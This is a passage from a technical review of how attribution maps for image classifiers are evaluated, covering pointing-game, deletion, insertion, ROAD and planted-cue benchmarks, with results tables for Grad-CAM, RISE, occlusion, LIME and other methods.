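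Ghorbani and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the methods are broken. Each map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at its own image, but that sensitivity changes abruptly between the two images. Their search also finds the worst possible change, so ordinary camera noise may change the map much less. Still, a map that holds for one image but not for an indistinguishable copy is of little use to someone who wants to know which region matters.

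Occlusion maps can also be unstable. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added weak random noise to handwritten digits. The noise barely affected the classifier's probabilities, but the maps from all the methods changed considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. LIME did worst, which the paper attributes to its use of a few whole superpixels. LIME's random sampling may also contribute, since its maps can vary between runs on the same image.

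An attacker who controls the network rather than the image can also fine-tune the network to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable, as Heo, Joo and Moon did in work cited by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Most of these failures depend on the network's architecture, so a method that works well on one network may do badly on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and explaining the predicted class each time.

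The main comparison is the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box around the object, and the method's score is the share of images with a hit. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so even random points scored 0.61.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
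| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the level of random points, while occlusion fell from 0.95 to 0.88 and RISE from 0.82 to 0.78. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between the methods' scores averaged only 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. A ranking of methods on ResNet-50 therefore does not reliably predict which will do best on a newer network.

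EfficientViT uses linear attention, which needs less compute than standard attention. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that it spreads information so widely that a cell no longer represents its own part of the image. Over 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's last feature maps varied about half as much from place to place as in Swin-B. But ViT-B/16 also lets every patch exchange information with every other, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on it, so wide mixing alone can't be the explanation.

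EfficientViT-B2 may also rely more on backgrounds, in which case Grad-CAM would be right to highlight them, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. In the occlusion test, covering part of the object had the largest effect in 88% of images, so in many of them Grad-CAM pointed away from a region that affected the score.

Grad-CAM++ has an additional weakness. It multiplies each positive gradient by a ratio of higher derivatives of the score with respect to the activation at that cell:

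S″ / (2S″ + ΣA · S‴)

where S″ and S‴ are the second and third derivatives and ΣA is the sum of the feature map's activations. If the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel, the ratio becomes enormous. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens when attention connects all the patches at once. On MaxViT-S, another transformer that mixes information across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of 100 images.

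A score of 1.00 in the table doesn't require a precise map, because a compact blob near the middle of the picture would fall inside most of the boxes. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total value that lies within the exact outline of the object. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure. Grad-CAM, which scored 1.00 on Swin-B in the table, scored only 0.51 here, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which is like SmoothGrad but uses the variance of the gradients over noisy copies instead of the mean, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. They did not compute this measure for occlusion or RISE.

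They also tested how much the maps change when the image changes slightly. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM (0.27) and RISE (0.33) maps changed far less than those from the plain gradient (0.77), occlusion (0.94) and LIME (1.31). On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's figure rose to 1.94, but a second implementation gave 0.27. This sevenfold difference is a reason to record the software and the layer with every map.

Some of the differences between networks may come from their size, which ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters. RISE may also have been at a disadvantage because it probably used few masks, which would have made its maps noisier. RISE normally runs the classifier many more times than sliding-window occlusion does, yet it took 0.67 seconds per image and occlusion took 11. The other possibility is that the occlusion program was unusually slow.

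The pointing game measures whether a map overlaps the object, not whether the network used that region, so a correct map scores a miss whenever the network relied on the background. Nishankar and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness directly by hiding small random sets of pixels and checking whether the output changed more when the map rated those pixels as important. The average correlation between the map's ratings and the change in output was between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method on every network, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Each set contained less than half a percent of the image, so hiding it may have changed the output too little to show which maps were right.

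## Scoring a map by deleting and restoring pixels

Nishankar and colleagues probably hid too few pixels at a time to separate good maps from bad ones. Deletion and insertion tests instead replace the whole image step by step, in the map's order of importance. Some test of this kind is necessary because attribution methods often disagree. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, compared maps from different methods for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found an average correlation between methods of 0.48 on ResNet-50 and 0.22 on ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network.

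### The two curves

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels disappear:

```
order  = pixels sorted from the highest map value to the lowest
canvas = the original image
curve  = [P(canvas)]
until no original pixels are left:
    replace the next N pixels in order with the fill
    add P(canvas) to curve
deletion score = area under curve (horizontal axis from 0 to 1)
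```

Insertion starts with an image that contains only fill, and each step copies the next N pixels back from the original. If a map ranks the pixels well, the probability falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

Suppose an image has four equal regions, and the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.8. Replacing or restoring the regions in the map's order gives these curves:

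| Share of image replaced or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each step covers a quarter of the axis, and the two end points count half, so the deletion score is 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) = 0.2. The insertion score is 0.25 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6. If both tests use the same fill, a map's insertion score equals the deletion score of that map with its pixel ranking reversed, because both procedures produce the same images. Both scores also depend on the starting probability, so comparing methods requires the same images and the same classifier.

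The two scores detect different mistakes. Region C doesn't affect the output of either toy model, min(1, A + B) or A × B. The table compares a correct ranking with one that puts C ahead of B.

| Ranking | min(1, A + B): deletion | min(1, A + B): insertion | A × B: deletion | A × B: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the evidence is redundant, inserting A alone restores the full score, so only deletion reveals the mistake. Only insertion reveals it when the classifier needs both regions, because deleting A alone destroys the score. The two tests can also disagree about real maps. For one photograph in Nieradzik and colleagues' paper, different variants of integrated gradients score best on deletion and insertion.

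Petsiuk and colleagues, who popularised the deletion and insertion tests, use a different fill for each. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contained. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because pixels restored to a flat canvas can form a misleading shape, such as an oval patch that might pass for a balloon. The blurred canvas also raised every method's insertion score, so scores from papers that use different canvases are not comparable.

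### RISE's results from 2018

These are the ResNet-50 results that Petsiuk and colleagues published for the ImageNet validation set:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE also had the best scores on VGG16. The comparison included no trivial control, meaning a map made without using the model, so readers can't tell whether 0.142 is far from a random ranking's score. The small standard deviations reported for RISE reflect only the random choice of masks.

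Another concern is that RISE and the deletion test both black out parts of the image and record the probability. If black patches lower the probability simply by their appearance (missingness bias), RISE's map will include that effect and score better on the deletion test because of it, while a gradient computed on the unmasked image can't include it. The results may therefore partly measure how closely each method resembles the test.

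There is also good evidence that resembling the test isn't enough to score well. The sliding window hides parts of the image too, yet it came last. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, recomputed the scores of many methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, using one constant fill for both tests. On ResNet-50, RISE still had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.125 against 0.139), but Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.563 against 0.480). Integrated gradients, which hides no regions, had a better deletion score than either, at 0.065.

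Integrated gradients also had the lowest insertion score of the existing methods, 0.154. Its maps are speckled, so deletion scatters small patches of fill across the photograph. This probably ruins the prediction without removing much of the evidence, as scattered black patches did in Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests. The texture of a map can therefore affect its score as much as how closely the method resembles the test. A method still has an unfair advantage when it uses the same fill as the test, and the simplest remedy is to include a test fill that no method used to make its maps.

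### Rankings that depend on the fill

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the fill affects deletion scores. They used more than 15 methods to explain a ResNet-50's predictions for over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and computed the scores with 11 fills. These included noise, single values such as black or the mean, local changes such as shuffling nearby pixels, and versions of the image that keep only part of its frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill, for both the ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could choose a fill to favour a particular method.

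The problem doesn't come from the complexity of deep networks, because it already appears in a weighted sum, S = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. With a fill of zero, removing pixel i lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ at that step and at every later one. The pixel removed first is missing from all d images in the test, the next from d − 1, and so on. If w₍ₖ₎ and x₍ₖ₎ are the weight and value of the pixel removed at step k, the total reduction over the whole test is

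Σₖ (d − k + 1) · w₍ₖ₎x₍ₖ₎

This is largest when the pixels are ordered from the highest product wᵢxᵢ to the lowest. Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients with a black starting image all rank pixels by this product. So does RISE, whose value for pixel i is half the product plus a constant shared by all pixels. All four are therefore optimal with a zero fill.

If the fill instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, pixel i changes the score by wᵢ/2 on average, regardless of its original value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both equal wᵢ in this model, are optimal for this fill, but their proof has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the most negative weights, the reverse of the gradient's order. Their conclusion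 would hold if the noise were subtracted. Whether noise is added or subtracted, the best ranking depends only on the weights. With a black fill, it depends on the products of the weights and pixel values.

The correct ranking of pixels depends on the fill that replaces them. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 5 and a value of 1, and pixel B has a weight of 1 and a value of 10. Blacking out A lowers the score by 5 and blacking out B lowers it by 10, so B should rank first. If each pixel is instead darkened by 0.5, A lowers the score by 2.5 and B by 0.5, so A should rank first.

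On ResNet-50, insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. At each step, they measured how far the image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps when the image was out of distribution, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from a few early steps, when the image was still mostly intact. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill, so a map scores well if its top pixels quickly turn that image into something the network recognises. This may be why the choice of fill mattered less for insertion, although such a map may also have found the right evidence.

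Among existing fills, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training images. Picard and colleagues therefore made a separate fill for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. This fill removed more information than the others and stayed closer to the training images. But scores are harder to compare across networks because each has its own fill, and the search may not find the best image.

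They also advise against using a generator to fill in the missing content, because the generator can add evidence as well as restore it. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, the generator will paint snow over the dog too. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* still proposes this kind of test, using a diffusion model to reconstruct the hidden regions so that the test images stay realistic. The test would work better for a network that relies on the object than for one that relies on the background.

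Another proposal is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. Blücher and colleagues found that this made rankings more consistent, but when Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 fills and 12 methods, the ranking still depended on the fill.

Large differences can survive a change of fill. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared RISE, integrated gradients and their own method, Ra-NEM, on a ConvNeXt. These are the insertion scores minus the deletion scores:

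| Fill | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order with every fill, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur. A small lead with one fill could easily disappear with another.

### Retraining and imputation

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain) to make the altered images closer to those the classifier was trained on. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, then trains a new classifier on the altered training images. If the new classifier is still accurate, the deleted pixels were not the only useful ones. Several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings on this test, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

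ROAR has the same weaknesses as DiffROAR and Carter and colleagues' retraining test, and it requires a new round of training for every method and every share of pixels removed. However, retraining is meant to address the shift away from the training images, which *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, still describes as a major concern with tests that skip retraining.

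ROAD (Remove and Debias), from 2022, tries to avoid both retraining and obvious gaps. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the gap blends into its surroundings. It removes pixels from the top of the ranking in one run and from the bottom in another. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the score as

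ROAD = (1/|K|) · Σₖ (P after removing the lowest-ranked share k − P after removing the highest-ranked share k)

where K is the set of shares removed. They use 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. In the four-region example above, with shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, the differences would be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, for a score of 0.53.

A random ranking has an expected ROAD score of zero, because its top and bottom are equally random. This makes the score easier to interpret than a deletion score of 0.108, which means little by itself. However, ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so a map with one sharp peak and a nearly flat map get the same score if they rank the pixels identically. Like blur, ROAD's fill may also preserve the colour the classifier was using, because it draws on the removed pixel's neighbours.

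### Maps made without consulting the model

A simple way to test the score itself is to compute it for a map that contains no information about the model. If that map scores well, a good score for Grad-CAM or RISE is little evidence that the method finds the regions the model uses.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built such a map, called Fake-CAM, to test two popular scores. Both scores are computed by multiplying the image by the map, which darkens pixels where the map's values are low, and running the classifier on the result. Average Drop is the mean percentage by which the class score falls, and Average Increase is the percentage of images for which it rises. Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0, so multiplying by it leaves the image almost unchanged. The table gives the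 ResNet-50 results, with the deletion and insertion scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 |

Fake-CAM beat the real methods on Average Drop and Average Increase but mostly scored poorly on deletion and insertion. VGG-16 was an exception, where it scored 35.70 on insertion, higher than three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM at 19.56. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same value, so their order depends on how the program breaks ties, and this arbitrary order raised the class score faster than Grad-CAM's ranking did.

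Poppi and colleagues combined Average Drop with two other measures into a score called ADCC. One of these, complexity, penalises maps that highlight a large area. The other, coherency, checks whether the map stays the same when the method is applied again to the image multiplied by the map. ADCC is the harmonic mean:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

This gave Fake-CAM a score close to zero because Fake-CAM highlights the whole image. Domeniconi and colleagues then found a trivial map, HalfCAM, that also does well on ADCC. It is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying an image by it only halves the brightness, which classifiers usually tolerate. HalfCAM has a complexity of 0.5 and a coherency of 1, so with an Average Drop of 10% its ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, close to the 0.75 that Poppi and colleagues reported for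 Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. In tests on 1,000 photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's scores on Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. ROAD gave low scores to HalfCAM, to a nearly uniform map like Fake-CAM, and to a map of random values.

Random noise is the most common control for deletion and insertion. *EvalAttAI* (2023) uses a map of Gaussian noise and reports each method's scores relative to it. Noise is easy to beat, and a blob at the centre of the image is a harder control. If Grad-CAM beats noise but not the blob, its advantage over noise may come only from choosing a compact area near the centre.

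Nieradzik and colleagues tested several scores with trivial maps and report that only their own passed every check. Instead of replacing pixels, their test shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that most reduces the score, then undoes the shifts in the map's order. This keeps the images close to real photographs, but it may favour gradient methods. If the shift has size ε, undoing it at pixel i raises the score by about

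ε · |∂S/∂xᵢ|

For very small shifts, ranking by gradient size is therefore the best possible ranking. SmoothGrad came first among the 16 methods tested, which may be partly due to how the test works, just as black masks may help RISE in the deletion test.

### A random control under four fills

The breast MRI study in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026) shows how useful a control and a second fill can be. It used a vision transformer that classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans. The table gives deletion scores for four methods and a random ranking.

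| Ranking | Extreme black | Darkest value in the scan | Extreme white | Patch removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients for the class. For the last column, the program removes patches from the attention calculation instead of painting over them.

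With extreme black, the 95% interval was 0.338 to 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.348 to 0.363 for the random ranking, so the test barely separates them. HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. The gap between Grad-CAM and random was 0.008 with extreme black and 0.176 with removed patches. The problem seems to be how extreme the fill is, not how dark, because filling with the darkest value in each scan separated the methods from random quite well. Extreme black lies far below any value in the scans and probably disrupts the classifier wherever it appears.

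The result also depended on the test. With removed patches, Grad-SAM clearly beat random on deletion. On insertion, it scored 0.525 (interval 0.486 to 0.564), compared with 0.505 for random (interval 0.471 to 0.539). These intervals overlap, so the insertion test gives no good reason to prefer Grad-SAM to a random ranking.

Some methods have a further advantage because they make their maps specifically for the class that the test measures. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking's 0.512. Attention rollout makes one map for all classes, so comparing it with Grad-CAM partly measures the benefit of being given the class. The study covers only one modest classifier, but tests of other classifiers could include a control and a second fill just as easily.

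### Maps optimised for the score

A map that beats the controls has not necessarily found the evidence the classifier originally used. Zhang and McMillan showed this with EQO, a method that adjusts five nested masks, keeping from 10% to 90% of the image, to maximise the class logit. On ResNet-50, EQO had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method in their comparison, but its maps were broken into small fragments.

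To find out whether the restored score depended on the same features as the original prediction, they ran a further test:

1. Run the classifier on the original image, and set to zero the channel near the end of the network whose loss lowers the class probability most. Continue with further channels until the probability has halved.
2. Keep those channels at zero and compute the map's insertion score again.
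3. Divide the new score by the original one to get the ratio ρ.

A high ρ means that the restored pixels produce the class through other features, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. On ResNet-50, ρ was 0.82 for EQO, 0.43 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for RISE. On VGG16, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels left about 99% of every method's score, so the number of channels lost doesn't explain the drop for the ordinary methods.

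EQO could make a network predict a requested class from a completely black picture. It filled deleted pixels with a different constant colour, so the mask could create a pattern of black and filled areas that served as evidence for the class. In these trials, ResNet-50 gave the requested label 97.1% of the time.

Checking the deletion score would have revealed a reason for concern, since EQO scored 0.207 on ResNet-50, worse than RISE's 0.125 and Grad-CAM's 0.139. Zhang and McMillan also built a version that blocks changes to the mask that would push the network's internal activations further from their original values. One variant had an insertion score of 0.626 and a ρ of 0.458, and it produced the requested label from a black picture in only 0.1% of trials.

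The ratio ρ is better for comparing methods than for certifying a map, because no value marks where a map becomes unfaithful. Setting channels to zero can also put the network in an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that hid patches instead of channels did not separate EQO (0.453) from two ordinary methods (0.462 and 0.467). Zhang and McMillan suggest that ROAD's fill might limit rerouting, but they tested only flat colours and blur.

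Ra-NEM, from October 2026, also optimises the curves directly, but it trains a network to produce maps for new images, much as Schinagl and colleagues' explainer does. For each training image, the program picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the map-making network to raise the probability of the original class. Choosing k at random approximates the area under the curve without computing every point.

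Averaged over four networks, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. Filtering noise out of the gradients raised the integrated gradients score only to 0.407. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took 12.8 seconds. On VGG16, however, Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes picks the wrong area because it predicts the map without testing the individual image.

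Ra-NEM is trained on these curves, so it is expected to do well on them. A more useful test measures how much of the image has to be blacked out before the label changes. On ResNet-50, this was 16.8% with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24.2% with RISE's and 31.3% with integrated gradients. But Ra-NEM was also trained with black fill. Ra-NEM can't adjust its map to each test image as EQO does, so it may be less prone to rerouting. The channel test would be a good way to check this.

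### The minimum for a usable score

Four additions make a deletion or insertion score usable for comparing maps:

1. **Trivial controls.** Score random noise and a blob at the centre on the same images, and report how far each method is from both.
2. **Two fills.** Use two different kinds, such as the mean colour and blur, with at least one that played no part in making the maps. If two methods swap places, the test has not shown which is better.
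3. **Intervals.** Subtract one method's score from the other's for each image, and report the mean difference ± 1.96 · SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of images. With a mean difference of 0.016, like the gap between RISE and Grad-CAM in 2018, and an SD of 0.10, the margin is 0.020 for 100 images and 0.006 for 1,000. Only the larger sample would show a difference.
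4. **Removal and restoration.** Report deletion and insertion separately as well as any combined score. A combined score can hide a failure like EQO's, where the best insertion score in the comparison came with a poor deletion score.

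## Checking both methods on models whose evidence is known

Nobody knew which parts of the images the networks had used in Nishankar and colleagues' pointing game. When a map marked the background, the test could not show whether the map was wrong or the network had used the background. Researchers can reduce this doubt by planting a cue in the training images, or by building the network so that only certain pixels can affect its output. They then check whether each method's maps mark the cue or those pixels.

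A network may not use all of a planted cue. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training images with only the objects at the edge. A map that correctly left the centre blank would therefore score lower if it were graded against the whole cue.

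*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that a network may also ignore a planted cue, even one that matches the label perfectly, if the original content of the images is enough for high accuracy. The paper reassigns some of the labels so that the original content predicts them less well and the network needs the cue. The absence of a cue can also be evidence. If one class has a watermark at the bottom and the other has one at the top, a network can recognise the first class by the lack of a watermark at the top, so the paper counts both places as correct.

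### Planted patches

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, trained 36 ImageNet classifiers to give a chosen label to any picture that contained a certain patch. They used three architectures (VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) and seven attribution methods. For each of 100 test pictures, they drew a box around the region that the map highlighted and computed

overlap = area shared by the box and the patch / area covered by either

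They then replaced the pixels inside the box with those of the original photograph and counted how often the classifier predicted the correct label again. This recovery rate largely avoids missingness bias because the replacement pixels are the true content. The table gives results for a plain grey square placed in the bottom right corner or at random.

| Network | Patch | Overlap: Grad-CAM | Overlap: occlusion | Recovery: Grad-CAM | Recovery: occlusion |
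|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20 pixels, corner | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| VGG16 | 60 pixels, corner | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| VGG16 | 20 pixels, random | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| VGG16 | 60 pixels, random | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 pixels, corner | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 60 pixels, corner | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 pixels, random | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
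| ResNet-50 | 60 pixels, random | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Occlusion had better overlap than Grad-CAM for every 20-pixel patch, while Grad-CAM did better for large patches at random positions. For large patches in the corner, which method did better depended on the network.

A method can have low overlap but high recovery. On ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel corner patch, Grad-CAM had an overlap of only 0.16 but a recovery rate of 1.00. If the box contained the whole patch, an overlap of 0.16 means it covered about 400/0.16 = 2,500 pixels, or a square 50 pixels wide. The map could hardly have been much tighter, because one cell of Grad-CAM's 7 × 7 grid is already 32 pixels wide. A box that is too large doesn't lower the recovery rate, since even a box around the whole picture would restore the original photograph every time.

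Lin and colleagues attribute occlusion's poor results on random patches to its window, which moves in fixed steps and may not line up with the patch. But a 60-pixel patch should be easier to hit than a 20-pixel one. Redundancy may be part of the reason. If a piece of the patch is enough for the model to predict the planted label, a small window leaves the rest visible and the score barely changes, as in min(1, A + B). But redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because occlusion did much better with large patches in the corner. Lin and colleagues kept the default window settings and note that others might have worked better.

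In one AlexNet example, a map located the patch almost perfectly, but the few pixels left after the repair were still enough to produce the planted label. The outline of the patch is therefore an imperfect standard for scoring maps, because a map that marked only the part the network needed would have a low overlap with it.

LIME had the best recovery rate on 22 of the 36 networks. A plain square probably forms its own superpixel, which would give LIME an advantage it wouldn't have with a cue that blends into its surroundings.

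Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that Lin and colleagues could not guarantee that the patch alone caused the change of label. Their own benchmark, BackX, uses a half-transparent watermark and restores the map's top-ranked pixels one by one instead of a whole box. For the planted class, it measures how much of the watermark's effect on the logit remains:

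remaining effect = (S_restored − S_clean) / (S_watermarked − S_clean)

If the planted class's logit is 2 for the clean picture, 12 with the watermark and 4 after the repair, the remaining effect is 0.2. BackX also measures how far the original class's logit recovers, since a map could highlight pixels whose repair disrupts the planted class without restoring the original one. All nine methods in the benchmark were better at lowering the planted class's logit than at restoring the original class's.

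Methods that compute gradients at single pixels, including integrated gradients, generally beat Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18 across three datasets. Guided Grad-CAM also did far better than Grad-CAM, though it did poorly in Kavak and Wachinger's tests. A watermark has sharp edges, which may suit a method that outlines shapes. The maps were no better at finding a more visible watermark.

The results also depended on each method's settings. Plain gradients did better with absolute values. Grad-CAM tended to do better with gradients of the probability, while integrated gradients tended to do better with gradients of the logit, though this difference shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion and LIME because they considered them unreliable and slow, so BackX can't show which family is better.

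### Birds with removable parts

Unlike a patch, which either produces the planted label or doesn't, an ordinary object has several parts that matter to different degrees. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. The program can render the same bird again with any of these parts removed, so removing a part requires no fill. Many training pictures also lacked parts, so a bird with no beak is not out-of-distribution.

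A part counts as important if the map's values inside it add up to more than a set share of the map's total. Three of the tests are:

- **Preservation:** keep only the important parts and check that the label stays the same, which tests whether they are sufficient.
- **Deletion:** remove the important parts and check that the label changes, which tests whether they are necessary.
- **Single part:** remove one part at a time and compare the fall in the logit with the part's total in the map. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two, the score is ½ + ρ/2, so 0.5 means no relation.

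| Network | Method | Preservation | Deletion | Single part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Grad-CAM and RISE failed the preservation and deletion tests on roughly a quarter to a third of the pictures, except for Grad-CAM on VGG16. Integrated gradients and LIME scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on the same tests. Hesse and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and RISE miss parts because their maps are coarse and the parts are small.

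A rough calculation supports this. An eye 10 pixels wide fills about a tenth of a cell 32 pixels wide. If the map spreads its value evenly over the cell, only a tenth of that value lies inside the eye, whereas a wing that fills its cell contains all of it. Hesse and colleagues widen each part's outline by about 2 pixels on every side, which raises the eye's share to about a fifth. So the map can peak at the eye and still give it a low importance score.

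Grid coarseness can't explain all the results. VGG16's last convolutional layer has a finer grid than ResNet-50's, which may be why Grad-CAM succeeded on VGG16. But ViT-B/16 has a similarly fine grid, and Grad-CAM did worse on it than on ResNet-50.

The bird classifiers may also use only some of the evidence. The available parts allow 2,592 combinations, but the dataset uses only 50, so two or three parts often identify a species. The preservation and deletion tests account for this because they check the network's own label, but the single-part test doesn't. If the tail and the wings are each enough to identify the species, removing either may barely change the network's output, and a map that correctly marks both can get a low score. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the network processes each part separately.

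### Photographs that cannot affect the score

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses a test called DiFull, in which it is certain that some parts of the image could not have affected a given output. The test arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid but passes each one through the network separately and gives each its own output. When a method explains the output for the top left photograph, the other three photographs can't have affected it. The bottom right photograph shows the same class as the top left, to catch methods that mark the class wherever it appears. The method's score is the share of its map's positive values that falls in the correct photograph, so a map with equal positive values everywhere scores 0.25.

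Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method on VGG11 and ResNet-18. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class. The same fault appeared in the network cut off from the bottom of the image. Occlusion did well because hiding a disconnected photograph cannot change the score.

RISE did poorly, although it also works by hiding pixels. Rao and colleagues explain that pixels in the wrong photograph share masks with pixels in the right one, so they get the same credit. Their test used only 1,000 masks, and more masks would average out much of this noise.

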